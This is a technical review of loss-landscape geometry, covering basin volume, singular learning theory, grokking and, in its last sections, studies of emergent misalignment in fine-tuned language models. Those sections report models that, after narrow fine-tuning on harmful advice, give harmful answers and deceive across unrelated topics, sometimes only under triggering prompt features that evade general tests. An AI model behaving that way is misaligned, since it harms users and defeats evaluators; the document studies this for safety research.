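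On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network trained on a given dataset had a larger basin in that dataset's loss landscape than networks trained on more data. This is a counterexample to the claim that flatter solutions generalise better, because the networks trained on more data generalise better despite their smaller basins. It is still consistent with training favouring large basins. Adding data raises the loss of the networks that fitted only the smaller set, so their large basins disappear, and a basin that was relatively small before can then be the largest one left.

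The basins that training found also shrank as the datasets grew. For the MNIST network, the largest distance the weights could move fell by about a third for each tenfold increase in data. With 10,000 weights, that would reduce the volume by a factor of about 10¹⁸³⁰. Adding correctly labelled examples shrank the basins, and adding the same number of wrongly labelled ones shrank them more. A small volume alone therefore doesn't show whether a network has memorised errors or learned more about the task.

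Within a single dataset, the usual relationship between larger basins and better test accuracy often held. SAM and smaller batches both produced larger basins and somewhat better test accuracy than ordinary training.

On two other tasks, separating points on a spiral and arithmetic with remainders, training sometimes found basins smaller than those of networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins could together take up more volume than a few large ones. This is possible, but it means basin measurements can't easily refute the second version, because nobody knows how many basins of each kind there are.

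The arithmetic task also showed grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after the network has fitted the training data. Fan and colleagues found that the basin shrank steadily throughout, but *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) reports that generalising solutions have an advantage in volume under grokking. These results can both be true because the first concerns the basin around a single network, while the second concerns the total volume of all networks with a given accuracy.

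### Explanation or restatement?

Saying that a network generalises because most of its fits generalise nearly restates the observation. Pakman and colleagues call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundational explanation. Whether a fit generalises depends on new examples, so the training set and architecture alone can't determine it. In the model with products of weights, random fits tend to ignore some inputs, which helps if the true rule depends on only a few inputs and hurts if it depends on all of them.

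The explanation is no longer circular if it first identifies which functions fill the volume. These can be derived from the architecture and the prior without test data, as Alexander and colleagues did for deep linear networks. A separate assumption, that the true function is simple in the same sense as those functions, then connects volume to generalisation. Madhow and Wang make this assumption explicit by requiring that some small network approximates the true function.

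Random search also gives a rough measure of how much the architecture contributes. For the base network on MNIST, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, random fits achieved 38% of gradient descent's improvement over chance with 30 examples and 83% with 600. On this measure, the architecture accounts for most of the generalisation once there are a few hundred examples, though gradient descent still makes half as many errors as random search.

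For the second version, volume is only one of two factors. Scherlis and Belrose write the odds that training ends in region A rather than region B as the ratio of the regions' volumes times the ratio of the average densities with which training reaches points in each region. The hypothesis requires the volume ratio to matter more. Basin measurements estimate only the volume ratio, and Peleg and Hein found that SGD moves from typical fits to better, rarer ones, which suggests that the density ratio can be large. Scherlis and Belrose propose measuring the volume of the starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour, which would give the probability of that behaviour directly.

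## Degeneracy: counting the directions that do not matter

The volume of a basin is hard to measure in a large network, and it depends on the chosen loss threshold. The statistician Sumio Watanabe built singular learning theory on a related quantity, the rate at which the volume shrinks as the threshold is lowered. This rate depends on how many directions in weight space affect the loss, but not on how sharply the loss curves along them.

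### When curvatures are zero

Around an ordinary minimum, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to one over the square root of the product of all the curvatures. If any curvature is zero, as many are in trained networks, this formula gives an infinite volume. Zero curvature also doesn't determine how the loss changes further out. The loss w⁴ has zero curvature at w = 0 but rises on both sides, whereas the loss along a valley floor stays constant.

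Watanabe's definition covers all these cases. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose expected loss on new data is within ε of the lowest possible, with each region weighted by a prior distribution. If the loss is analytic (equal to its Taylor series near every point), then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates them with the loss a²b², which is zero along both axes. The table compares this loss with a bowl and a straight valley when both weights are between −1 and 1.

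| Excess loss | λ | m | Area for ε = 0.0001 | Area for ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl, a² + b² | 1 | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.0000031 |
| Valley, a² | ½ | 1 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Crossing valleys, a²b² | ½ | 2 | 0.22 | 0.032 |

If ε becomes a hundred times smaller, the bowl's area shrinks by a factor of 100, the valley's by a factor of 10, and the crossing valleys' by a factor of only about 7. The two-weight network with output a·b·x can have either kind of valley. Its exact fits form smooth curves if the correct output for the input 1 is 1, and two crossing lines if the correct output is 0.

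When the directions act independently, a direction with ordinary curvature adds ½ to λ, a direction along which the loss rises as the fourth power of distance adds ¼, and a free direction adds nothing. An ordinary minimum with d weights therefore has λ = d/2, so 2λ is a kind of effective number of weights. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, also interpret λ as the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve the excess loss.

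Spare hidden units can make λ far smaller than d/2. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and compares the calculation to shopping on a budget. Suppose a network has one input, one output and ten tanh units, and the correct output is always zero. The ten incoming weights give a budget of 10, and the ten outgoing weights allow up to ten purchases. The items cost 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, which are the powers in the Taylor series of tanh. The budget covers the first three items and a seventh of the fourth. The bound is half the number of items bought, or about 1.57, whereas d/2 is 10 because the network has 20 weights. With one input, the bound agrees with the known value of λ.

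Mathematicians know the exact learning coefficient for only a few models, including deep linear networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes it for any two-variable polynomial with rational coefficients.

### What λ leaves out

A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse multiplies the volume of each tiny region by a nearly constant factor. This can change c, but not λ or m. On the curve ab = 1, for example, the sharpness varies without limit, but λ is ½ at every point. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) proves this invariance for a very general class of coordinate changes.

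Because of this invariance, λ does not measure how steep the walls are. A bowl with curvature 1 and a bowl with curvature 10,000 have the same λ, so a low λ does not imply low sharpness. A low λ also doesn't guarantee a larger basin at a given threshold. The narrow valley 1,000,000a² has a lower λ than the bowl a² + b², but it has the smaller area until ε falls below about 0.0000016.

### Fit against complexity

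Watanabe's main theorems concern Bayesian learning, which doesn't choose a single weight setting. It starts from the prior and multiplies the weight of each setting by the probability that setting assigns to the data. The result is the posterior distribution. The share of the posterior near a minimum w* is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the free energy:

F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

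Here n is the number of examples, L is the average loss on them (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer), and all logarithms are natural. The first term measures fit. The second measures complexity, and it arises because n examples can't reliably distinguish weight settings whose expected losses differ by less than about 1/n. The settings whose expected loss is within about 1/n of the lowest have a volume of about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n.

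With a million examples, log n is 13.8, so lowering λ by 10 lowers the free energy by about 138 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Lowering the loss by 0.00014 per example has the same effect. If two solutions have equal loss but their λ differs by 10, the region around the one with lower λ is about 10⁶⁰ times as probable.

As data accumulate, the first term grows in proportion to n but the second only in proportion to log n. The posterior may therefore favour a simple, less accurate solution at first and then switch abruptly to a complex, more accurate one. For example, if the complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower and its λ is 10 higher, then, ignoring the smaller terms, the odds favour the simple solution by about 19,000 to one with 8,000 examples and the complex one by about 2,700 to one with 10,000. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret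 Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) states that experiments have confirmed this theory for Bayesian learning in small models.

Watanabe also showed that, for large n, the expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n. For λ = 50 and 10,000 examples, that is 0.005 nats per example. This links geometry to generalisation more directly than any theorem about sharpness does, but it applies to predictions averaged over the whole posterior, not to one trained network. It also assumes that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true distribution. The result covers only new data from the same source as the training data, so a solution with a low λ may still use a shortcut that fails on other kinds of input.

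### Estimating λ

For a trained network, researchers estimate the local learning coefficient, which is λ computed only from weights near the solution w* that training reached. They sample nearby weights with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²)

where β is usually 1/log n and the second term keeps the samples close to w*. In practice, the sampler is gradient descent on small batches with Gaussian noise added at each step. The estimate is

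λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − L(w*))

In a direction with curvature h, the samples spread out until the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ), whatever h is. So each curved direction adds ½ to the estimate, and free directions add nothing.

The γ term makes this count approximate. A direction of curvature h adds ½h/(h + γ/(nβ)), so directions with curvature well below γ/(nβ) add almost nothing. For a million examples and γ = 100, γ/(nβ) is about 0.0014. The estimate therefore depends partly on the experimenter's choice of γ, which controls how close the samples stay to w*.

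Checkpoints from the middle of training cause a more serious problem, because they are usually not minima. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows that on a straight slope of steepness g, the samples drift downhill and the estimate becomes −(nβg)²/γ. With nβ = 1,000, γ = 10,000 and g = 0.1, the estimate is −1, although a true learning coefficient is always positive.

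Another estimator multiplies the variance of the loss among the samples by (nβ)². It doesn't need the loss at w*, but on the same slope it gives +1, even though the surface has no curvature. The variance it uses also includes noise from differences between batches. When Cai trained five small networks on MNIST, batch noise accounted for 77.5% of the measured variance after 40 passes through the data. The uncorrected estimate fell between passes 40 and 100 in every run. With the noise subtracted, the estimate dipped in the middle of training and rose again.

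### Stages in transformer training

Kurumadani describes work by Hoogland and colleagues, who estimated λ throughout transformer training. Changes in the estimate divided training into stages, many of which coincided with recognisable changes in the networks' internal structure and behaviour. Levine notes that such studies have mostly used fairly small networks and that their validation is still preliminary.

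Wang and Murfet experimented on one of the same models, a two-layer language model with eight attention heads per layer and about 3 million weights, trained for 50,000 steps. Such models develop an induction circuit, in which some heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and others predict the word that followed it. Wang and Murfet measured how much each training token affects the slack in each head, meaning how far the head's weights can vary without raising the loss much. They used these measurements to find the tokens most closely linked to the circuit. They then retrained the model with those tokens given 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their normal weight, using four random seeds for each weighting.

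With zero weight, the circuit barely formed. Normally trained models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with fourfold weight often had three and formed them sooner. This is good evidence that the measurements detect internal structure. It is weaker evidence for the theory of selection, because removing repeated phrases from the training signal should prevent a circuit for repeated phrases from forming, whatever method is used to identify those phrases.

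### Grokking as a change of basin

Cullen and colleagues explain the delayed generalisation in grokking as a move from a memorising basin to a generalising one with a lower λ. The training loss is close to zero in both, so the free energy depends mainly on λ.

They studied networks with one hidden layer that add two numbers modulo a prime p. Each hidden unit squares its input, and has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves the function unchanged, so one of the unit's 3p directions is free. For K units in general position, and K not too large, the result is

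λ = K(3p − 1)/2

With p = 97 and 100 units, λ is 14,500, just below 14,550, which is half the number of weights. A solution that uses only 20 distinct units would have a λ of 2,900 if the set of equivalent solutions is smooth there. Nearly all the simplification therefore comes from using fewer units, not from the rescaling symmetry. Cullen and colleagues report that estimates of λ follow the onset of generalisation during training and correlate with how severe the grokking is.

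The theory doesn't explain the delay. The dataset stays the same throughout grokking, and so does the posterior. Free energy indicates which basin the posterior favours, but not when training will reach it. Cullen and colleagues make this distinction and attribute the timing to the optimiser. The free-energy comparison uses the training loss, because a memorising network is not a minimum of the expected loss on new data. Watanabe's λ/n formula therefore doesn't give that network's test error.

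Fan and colleagues observed that basins shrink steadily during grokking. This doesn't contradict this account, because they measured basin size at a fixed loss threshold, where size depends on the constant c as well as λ.

A low λ might also favour solutions that people can understand. Trained networks often do modular addition with sines and cosines. Levine lists as an open problem whether, in a network like the one Cullen and colleagues studied, every exact fit with the lowest λ must also use sines and cosines. The smallest interesting case has p = 5 and nine hidden units.

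### Choosing data to select a rule

Wang and Murfet tested the theory of selection more directly by training small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets are correctly nested. They left out of the training data every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Checking the nesting and comparing the two counts then both fit the training data perfectly. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, because the counting rule wrongly accepts them all.

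Since both rules have zero training loss, the posterior should favour the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet estimated how each training string affects λ for each rule, and used the results to design two sets of extra strings. Strings in the first set were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, and adding them was expected to raise λ for the nesting rule. Strings in the second set had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and adding them was expected to raise λ for the counting rule. Both rules reject all of these strings, so the new data don't directly favour either rule. Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each dataset.

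| Training data | Mean accuracy on the left-out strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| With extra almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

Both changes had the intended effect on behaviour, but only the first changed λ as planned. Measurements on 15 of the original networks showed that the first change raised λ for the nesting rule and hardly affected it for the counting rule. The second lowered λ for both rules, but more for nesting. In each case, training shifted towards the rule whose λ had fallen relative to the other's. This supports a connection between λ and the solutions SGD finds, but the extra strings also changed the gradients at every step, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of λ. Wang and Murfet call the match between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis.

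### Where gradient noise lingers

By standard physics, if the heat model of gradient noise were accurate, small steps would eventually distribute the weights in proportion to e^(−L/T), where T is the temperature. This has the same form as a posterior, with 1/T in place of n, so it would favour a low λ in the same way. But the noise in SGD can vanish at the most degenerate points.

Consider a network with output ab²x that should always return 0, trained with label noise. It fits perfectly if a = 0, where λ is ½, or if b = 0, where λ is ¼. The posterior concentrates on the line b = 0 because λ is lower there. On the line a = 0, each example's gradient is its error times (b², 0). The label noise therefore makes a fluctuate, and the weights drift towards b = 0, where the valley is less steep. SGD moves towards the solutions that the posterior favours, but ever more slowly as b shrinks.

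If the output is a²b³x instead, λ is ¼ on the line a = 0 and ⅙ on the line b = 0, so the posterior again favours b = 0. But each example's gradient is now its error times (2ab³, 3a²b²), which is zero on both lines. The slope and the gradient noise are therefore both zero on the line a = 0, so weights there stay where they are, however long training lasts.

Even without noise, descent slows as it approaches a degenerate minimum. With very small steps, going from w = 1 to w = 0.01 takes 2.3 units of time on the loss w² and 1,250 on w⁴. A network may therefore spend a long time near a degenerate point because the gradients there are tiny, not because of the volume around it.

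### Escape from degenerate wells

Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, calculate how long noisy descent stays in a degenerate region before it crosses to another. Their result extends Kramers' formula for ordinary wells. For d weights, a barrier of height ΔL and a low temperature T, the average time is proportional to

T^(λ − d/2) · (log 1/T)^(m−1) · e^(ΔL/T)

The weights stay near a minimum longer when λ is lower, because they have more room to move without escaping. At T = 0.01, lowering λ by 10 multiplies the escape time by 10²⁰ if the constants are equal. Raising the barrier by 0.46 would have the same effect.

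The proof assumes that the noise is equally strong in all directions and at all points, that the weights lie in a bounded, periodic space, and that the only relevant route between the two regions crosses one ordinary saddle. SGD doesn't satisfy the first assumption, and without label noise it never leaves a stable exact fit, whatever λ is. Wang and Zhu also point out that two separate regions may encode the same function, so the time between crossings may differ from how long a particular behaviour lasts.

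### Opposing staircases

In September 2026, Levine posed the connection between the posterior and gradient descent as a precise problem about deep linear networks. When these networks start from small weights, they learn the patterns in their data one at a time, strongest first. In a two-layer network, the learned strength a of a pattern with true strength s follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

in suitable units of time. From a start of 0.0001, a pattern of strength 1 is half learned at time 4.6 and one of strength 0.5 at time 8.5. If the patterns' strengths are far enough apart, the loss falls in steps, with a plateau near a saddle before each drop. The posterior moves from simple to complex solutions as data accumulate, so one might expect complexity to climb a matching staircase as the loss descends.

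The first difficulty is defining complexity at a saddle. Some nearby weights have a lower loss than the saddle, so the volume of weights whose loss is at most ε above the saddle's doesn't shrink to zero as ε does, and λ is undefined there. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that the intermediate stops in two-layer linear networks are strict saddles, so the difficulty arises at every plateau. Levine suggests one possible definition, based on the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, either above or below.

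In the smallest example, this candidate falls during training when it should rise. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², the loss near the saddle at a = b = 0 differs from ½ by about ab. The region where |ab| is below ε has an area of about 4ε·log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. After training, it is ½. In larger networks, the exponent can't exceed 1 at any strict saddle, because there are always nearby points with the same loss and a nonzero gradient, and around each of them the volume where the loss is within ε of that value is proportional to ε. The exponent therefore can't keep rising as the network learns more patterns, so a rising staircase would need a different measure of complexity. No solution to Levine's problem appears to have been published by early December 2026.

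Elliott and colleagues observed opposing staircases in an experiment with reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it. Their agent had to find a goal on a grid. The goal was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region by a fixed route, passing through the goal if it could, and finally it went straight to the goal wherever it was. At each transition, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward narrowed sharply while the estimate of λ rose. Elliott and colleagues also proved a version of Watanabe's free-energy formula for reinforcement learning, but it too describes a posterior, so whether gradient descent must follow the same pattern remains unproved.

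## Fine-tuned language models: does stability explain which behaviour is learned?

The nesting and counting rules both fit the bracket data but give different answers on new strings. Fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model further on a smaller dataset, can likewise allow different behaviours that fit the training data but differ on new inputs. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad behaviour in one narrow field makes it behave badly in general.

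A model can fit examples of harmful medical advice by giving bad advice only on medical questions (the narrow solution) or on all topics (the general solution). In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why training ends at the general solution, and found that it is both more efficient and more stable. Experts who answered a pre-registered survey had failed to predict the general behaviour.

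### Forcing the narrow solution

To compare the two solutions, Soligo and colleagues first had to produce a narrow one. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a chat model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice from other fields didn't separate the two behaviours. With five good examples for each harmful one, general misalignment still appeared. With twelve, it disappeared, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

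They succeeded by penalising changes in the model's behaviour outside medicine. The new loss was

L(w) + β · KL

where L is the loss on the bad medical advice and KL is the divergence between the predictions of the original and fine-tuned models on questions from other fields. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With a high β, training produced models that gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. With a lower β, some models only looked narrow. When the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights, these models became generally misaligned.

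They trained pairs of narrow and general solutions in three ways, always changing layer 24 of a 48-layer model. The simplest used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the layer's activations (the values it passes on). The other two used low-rank adapters (LoRA), one of rank 1 and one of rank 32, which keep the original weight matrix fixed and add the product of two thin matrices to it.

### Efficiency and stability

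A solution is efficient, in their sense, if it reaches a low loss with small changes to the weights. They multiplied each set of fine-tuned weights by a range of factors and computed the loss at each size. The narrow solutions typically needed larger weights to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than that of the general solutions.

To measure stability, they replaced the fine-tuned weights x with

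√(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. At every noise level ε, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. This tests perturbation robustness, not dynamical stability.

The narrow solution has a higher loss even though it gives bad medical advice about as often as the general solution. One possible reason is that it needs an internal gate that recognises medical questions, and even rare gate failures can add a lot to the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the general solution gives every harmful training answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The narrow solution gives 0.6 when its gate works, but 0.001 on the 5% of questions where it fails, so its average loss is 0.83. However, language models usually recognise medical questions easily, so it isn't clear that a gate would fail this often.

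### The same curvature, a different result

A model with two weights can reproduce both findings without any difference in flatness. Let the amount of bad advice be 2g + n on medical questions and 2g on all others. Training asks for an amount of 2 on medical questions:

L = ½(2g + n − 2)²

The narrow solution is g = 0, n = 2, with a weight vector of length 2. Gradient descent starting from zero ends at g = 0.8, n = 0.4, with a weight vector of length 0.89. The second solution gives the required 2 on medical questions and 1.6 on all others. Training produces general misalignment here because gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the shortest weight vector.

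The sharpness is 5 at both solutions, but in the noise test, with ε = 0.1 and y as long as x, the loss rises to about 0.08 at the narrow solution and 0.00005 at the general one. Longer weights receive more noise, and the noise at the general solution happens to point along the valley floor. The score on a test of this form therefore depends on both the length of the weights and the curvature of the loss, so a better score doesn't show that a solution is flatter.

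The more efficient direction can even be the one with higher curvature. In the example, a change in g affects the output twice as much as an equal change in n, so the curvature is 4 along g and 1 along n, and descent moves mostly along g.

### Why the narrow solution reverts

Soligo and colleagues also took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training on the medical data. Both the steering vector and the adapters returned to the general solution.

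Lower robustness isn't enough to cause this. In the two-weight example, the gradient at the narrow solution is zero, so at any learning rate below 0.4, descent stays there after the penalty is removed. The real models must have differed in some other way.

The simplest explanation is that the narrow solution was a minimum of the penalised loss but not of L itself. At such a minimum, the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel (∇L = −β∇KL). Without the penalty, the gradient of L remains and training moves the weights downhill. The narrow solution's higher training loss fits this explanation, as does the reverse experiment, in which a model that had already learned the general solution eventually learned the narrow one after the penalty was added.

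Alternatively, the narrow solution may be a true minimum of L that is dynamically unstable at the learning rate used in the experiment. Repeating the experiment at a much lower rate would help to tell these explanations apart, because gradient descent can stay at a minimum if the rate is low enough, but it moves off a slope at any rate, though more slowly at a lower one.

Differences between datasets can also make a solution look stable. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples realigned the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and training on risky advice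 could misalign the realigned model again.

### Looking for other minima

If stability determines which minimum training reaches, changing the learning-rate schedule might change the learned behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, 2026) tested several schedules while fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using LoRA. The schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, restarted it partway through, or raised and lowered it in cycles.

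They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score. A large difference in score could mean that the better run had found a different minimum. Another language model scored harmlessness from 0 to 100, and the table gives the largest difference they found.

| Number of test questions | Harmfulness benchmark | General user questions |
|---|---|---|
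| 24 | 15.7 | 18.8 |
| 50 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| 200 | – | 4.1 |
| 320 | 2.1 | – |

The large differences came mostly from testing on too few questions. With more questions, training loss predicted the score fairly well. Runs that fitted the risky advice more closely were more misaligned, and on the 320-question benchmark the correlation between loss and harmlessness was 0.75.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their schedules may never have reached a meaningfully different minimum. They also didn't measure sharpness, so their result is weak evidence about stability. Soligo and colleagues showed in their KL experiments that a narrow solution can exist, at least for medical advice, but they reached it by changing the loss. Zhang and colleagues changed the schedule and saw no sign of a comparable solution.

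### What the model has already learned

The original model may matter more than the schedule. Zhang and colleagues recorded its activations on each test question before fine-tuning and used them to predict how harmless the answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained between 20% and 50% of the variation among questions. Activations from the pre-trained model, which had no safety training, also predicted harmlessness.

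This shows that the original model helps determine which questions will get the worst answers. It doesn't show that one could have predicted that general misalignment would occur, because the predictor was trained on the scores of models that were already misaligned. The fine-tuning data also affected which questions got the worst answers.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides more direct evidence through an intervention. The researchers identified a small set of directions in the original model's activations. When they removed the activations' components along these directions throughout fine-tuning, the model did not become broadly misaligned. In contrast, 27.5% of answers were misaligned when they removed the same number of random directions. Adding the identified directions to the original model's activations made it broadly misaligned without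 fine-tuning.

Removing the same directions from the weight gradients, however, changed nothing. What the model learned depended on what it could represent during training, and restricting the weights' movement in this way didn't stop it from representing the same things. Soligo and colleagues also found that different fine-tuning datasets lead to the same direction for general misalignment, and that on the kind of text used in pre-training, this direction has more influence than the narrow one. Pre-training may therefore have made general misalignment easy to learn, though why it would do so is still an open question.

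### Leaving the pre-trained basin

Curvature can also help predict what a model will lose during fine-tuning. Kalra and colleagues, who used critical sharpness to follow pre-training, extended it to two losses. Let d be the update direction for a new task with loss L₂. The relative critical learning rate η_c is the smallest η for which

L₁(w − ηd) > L₁(w)

where L₁ is the loss on something the model should retain. Relative critical sharpness is 2/η_c. For small steps it is approximately

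dᵀH₁d / (g₁ · d)

where g₁ and H₁ are the gradient and Hessian of L₁, and g₁ · d is positive. A high value can therefore mean that L₁ curves steeply along the update, or merely that the update does little to lower L₁. With a curvature of 10, reducing g₁ · d from 1 to 0.1 raises the relative critical sharpness from 10 to 100.

They applied this to OLMo-2 7B, using mixtures of mathematical text and web text from its pre-training. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the value for web text was about ten times as high as for the other tasks, so even a small step would raise the pre-training loss. When it was almost all web text, the mathematical tasks limited the step size instead. The curves crossed at about 70% web text, the mixture that allowed the highest learning rate that was safe for all the tasks.

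They then trained the model on a billion tokens at various learning rates and mixtures. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was usually highest when the learning rate was above the threshold at which the model leaves the pre-trained basin. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, was best preserved when the model stayed in the basin. The best compromise was a learning rate of 0.00003 with about 60% web text, close to the predicted 70%.

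The prediction is useful because measuring η_c takes much less compute than doing many training runs. But it covers only the first step from the original model. Leaving the basin can be good or bad depending on the task, so we can't judge from retention alone which model is better.

### Curvature around safe behaviour

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to safety. It identifies the directions in weight space that most change the model's predictions on examples of safe answers. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task may at first move the weights at right angles to these directions, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can bend the path towards them.

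For example, suppose the fine-tuning loss is −x(1 + y) and the safety loss is 50y². From (0, 0), gradient flow starts straight along x, which doesn't affect the safety loss. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2, so the safety loss is about 12.5t⁴. Doubling this short training time makes the safety loss about 16 times as high.

Springer and colleagues prove that safety loss grows at least this fast early in training if the curvature does bend the path towards the sensitive directions. They call the damage inevitable under that condition, but measuring the bending in their models was too expensive. Instead they tested a simpler score, ΔᵀFΔ, where Δ is the total change in the weights and F is the Fisher information matrix for 100 safe answers. (They computed it in a compressed form.)

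In two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion weights, the score separated most harmful datasets from benign ones after full fine-tuning. Bad medical advice and risky financial advice scored about as high as openly harmful data. One exception was a set of ordinary instructions that damaged safety but scored close to benign data. The score didn't clearly track harmfulness with LoRA, which most of the emergent misalignment experiments here used.

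Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk before deployment. Computing it requires the fine-tuned weights but no testing on harmful requests, so it can't be used to assess a dataset before a model has been trained on it.

### When training changes too little

Training a model to behave well often doesn't generalise widely, though it should if general solutions were always more efficient and stable than narrow ones. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently affect the model's behaviour in only a limited range of situations.

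Anthropic found that other training did improve behaviour on tests very different from the training data. This training used documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave), stories about admirable AIs and conversations about ethical dilemmas. Demonstrations of the desired behaviour were often not enough, and explanations of why some actions are better than others worked better.

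These reports don't contradict the measurements on medical advice, because nobody has reported the same measurements for training on good behaviour. A chat model already behaves well in most situations, so a small local correction may fit new examples of good conduct with the least change to the weights. Harmful advice conflicts with what the model has learned, so learning to behave badly in general may change the weights less than learning to give only bad medical advice. One could test this by training narrow and general versions of a good behaviour and comparing their weight norms and losses. The advantage of general solutions has so far been measured only for particular datasets and models.

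Training can also produce solutions that are general only in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning lowers the loss partly by changing a model's overall tendencies and partly by tying new tendencies to features of the training prompts, such as a code template. Mixing in good data or realigning the model afterwards can remove the overall change but leave the tendencies tied to prompt features. Prompts with those features then bring out harmful advice, extreme views and deception on unrelated topics. A model that passes a test of general questions may therefore still be broadly misaligned in some contexts.

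### Ranking solutions and naming them

The geometric measurements are most informative once researchers have specified the behaviours to compare. Soligo and colleagues needed non-medical questions both to produce a narrow solution and to recognise it. Springer and colleagues started from safe answers, and Kalra and colleagues started from two chosen losses. In the bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet could target the learning coefficient of each rule because they already knew both rules.

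Geometry can rank two such solutions by the weight change they need, the noise they tolerate or the size of the low-loss region around them. Some of these rankings help explain what training does, as the shortest fit does in the two-weight example. But a ranking can't be more reliable than the labels given to the solutions' behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured rates of emergent misalignment can change substantially when a different judge or threshold scores the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

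The training loss contains no such labels. Suppose that g in the two-weight example stood for a formal writing style that the medical examples happened to share, rather than bad advice in general. Every loss, weight norm and curvature would be the same, and descent would still end at g = 0.8 and n = 0.4. But the model would answer other questions formally instead of harmfully, and only those answers would reveal the difference.
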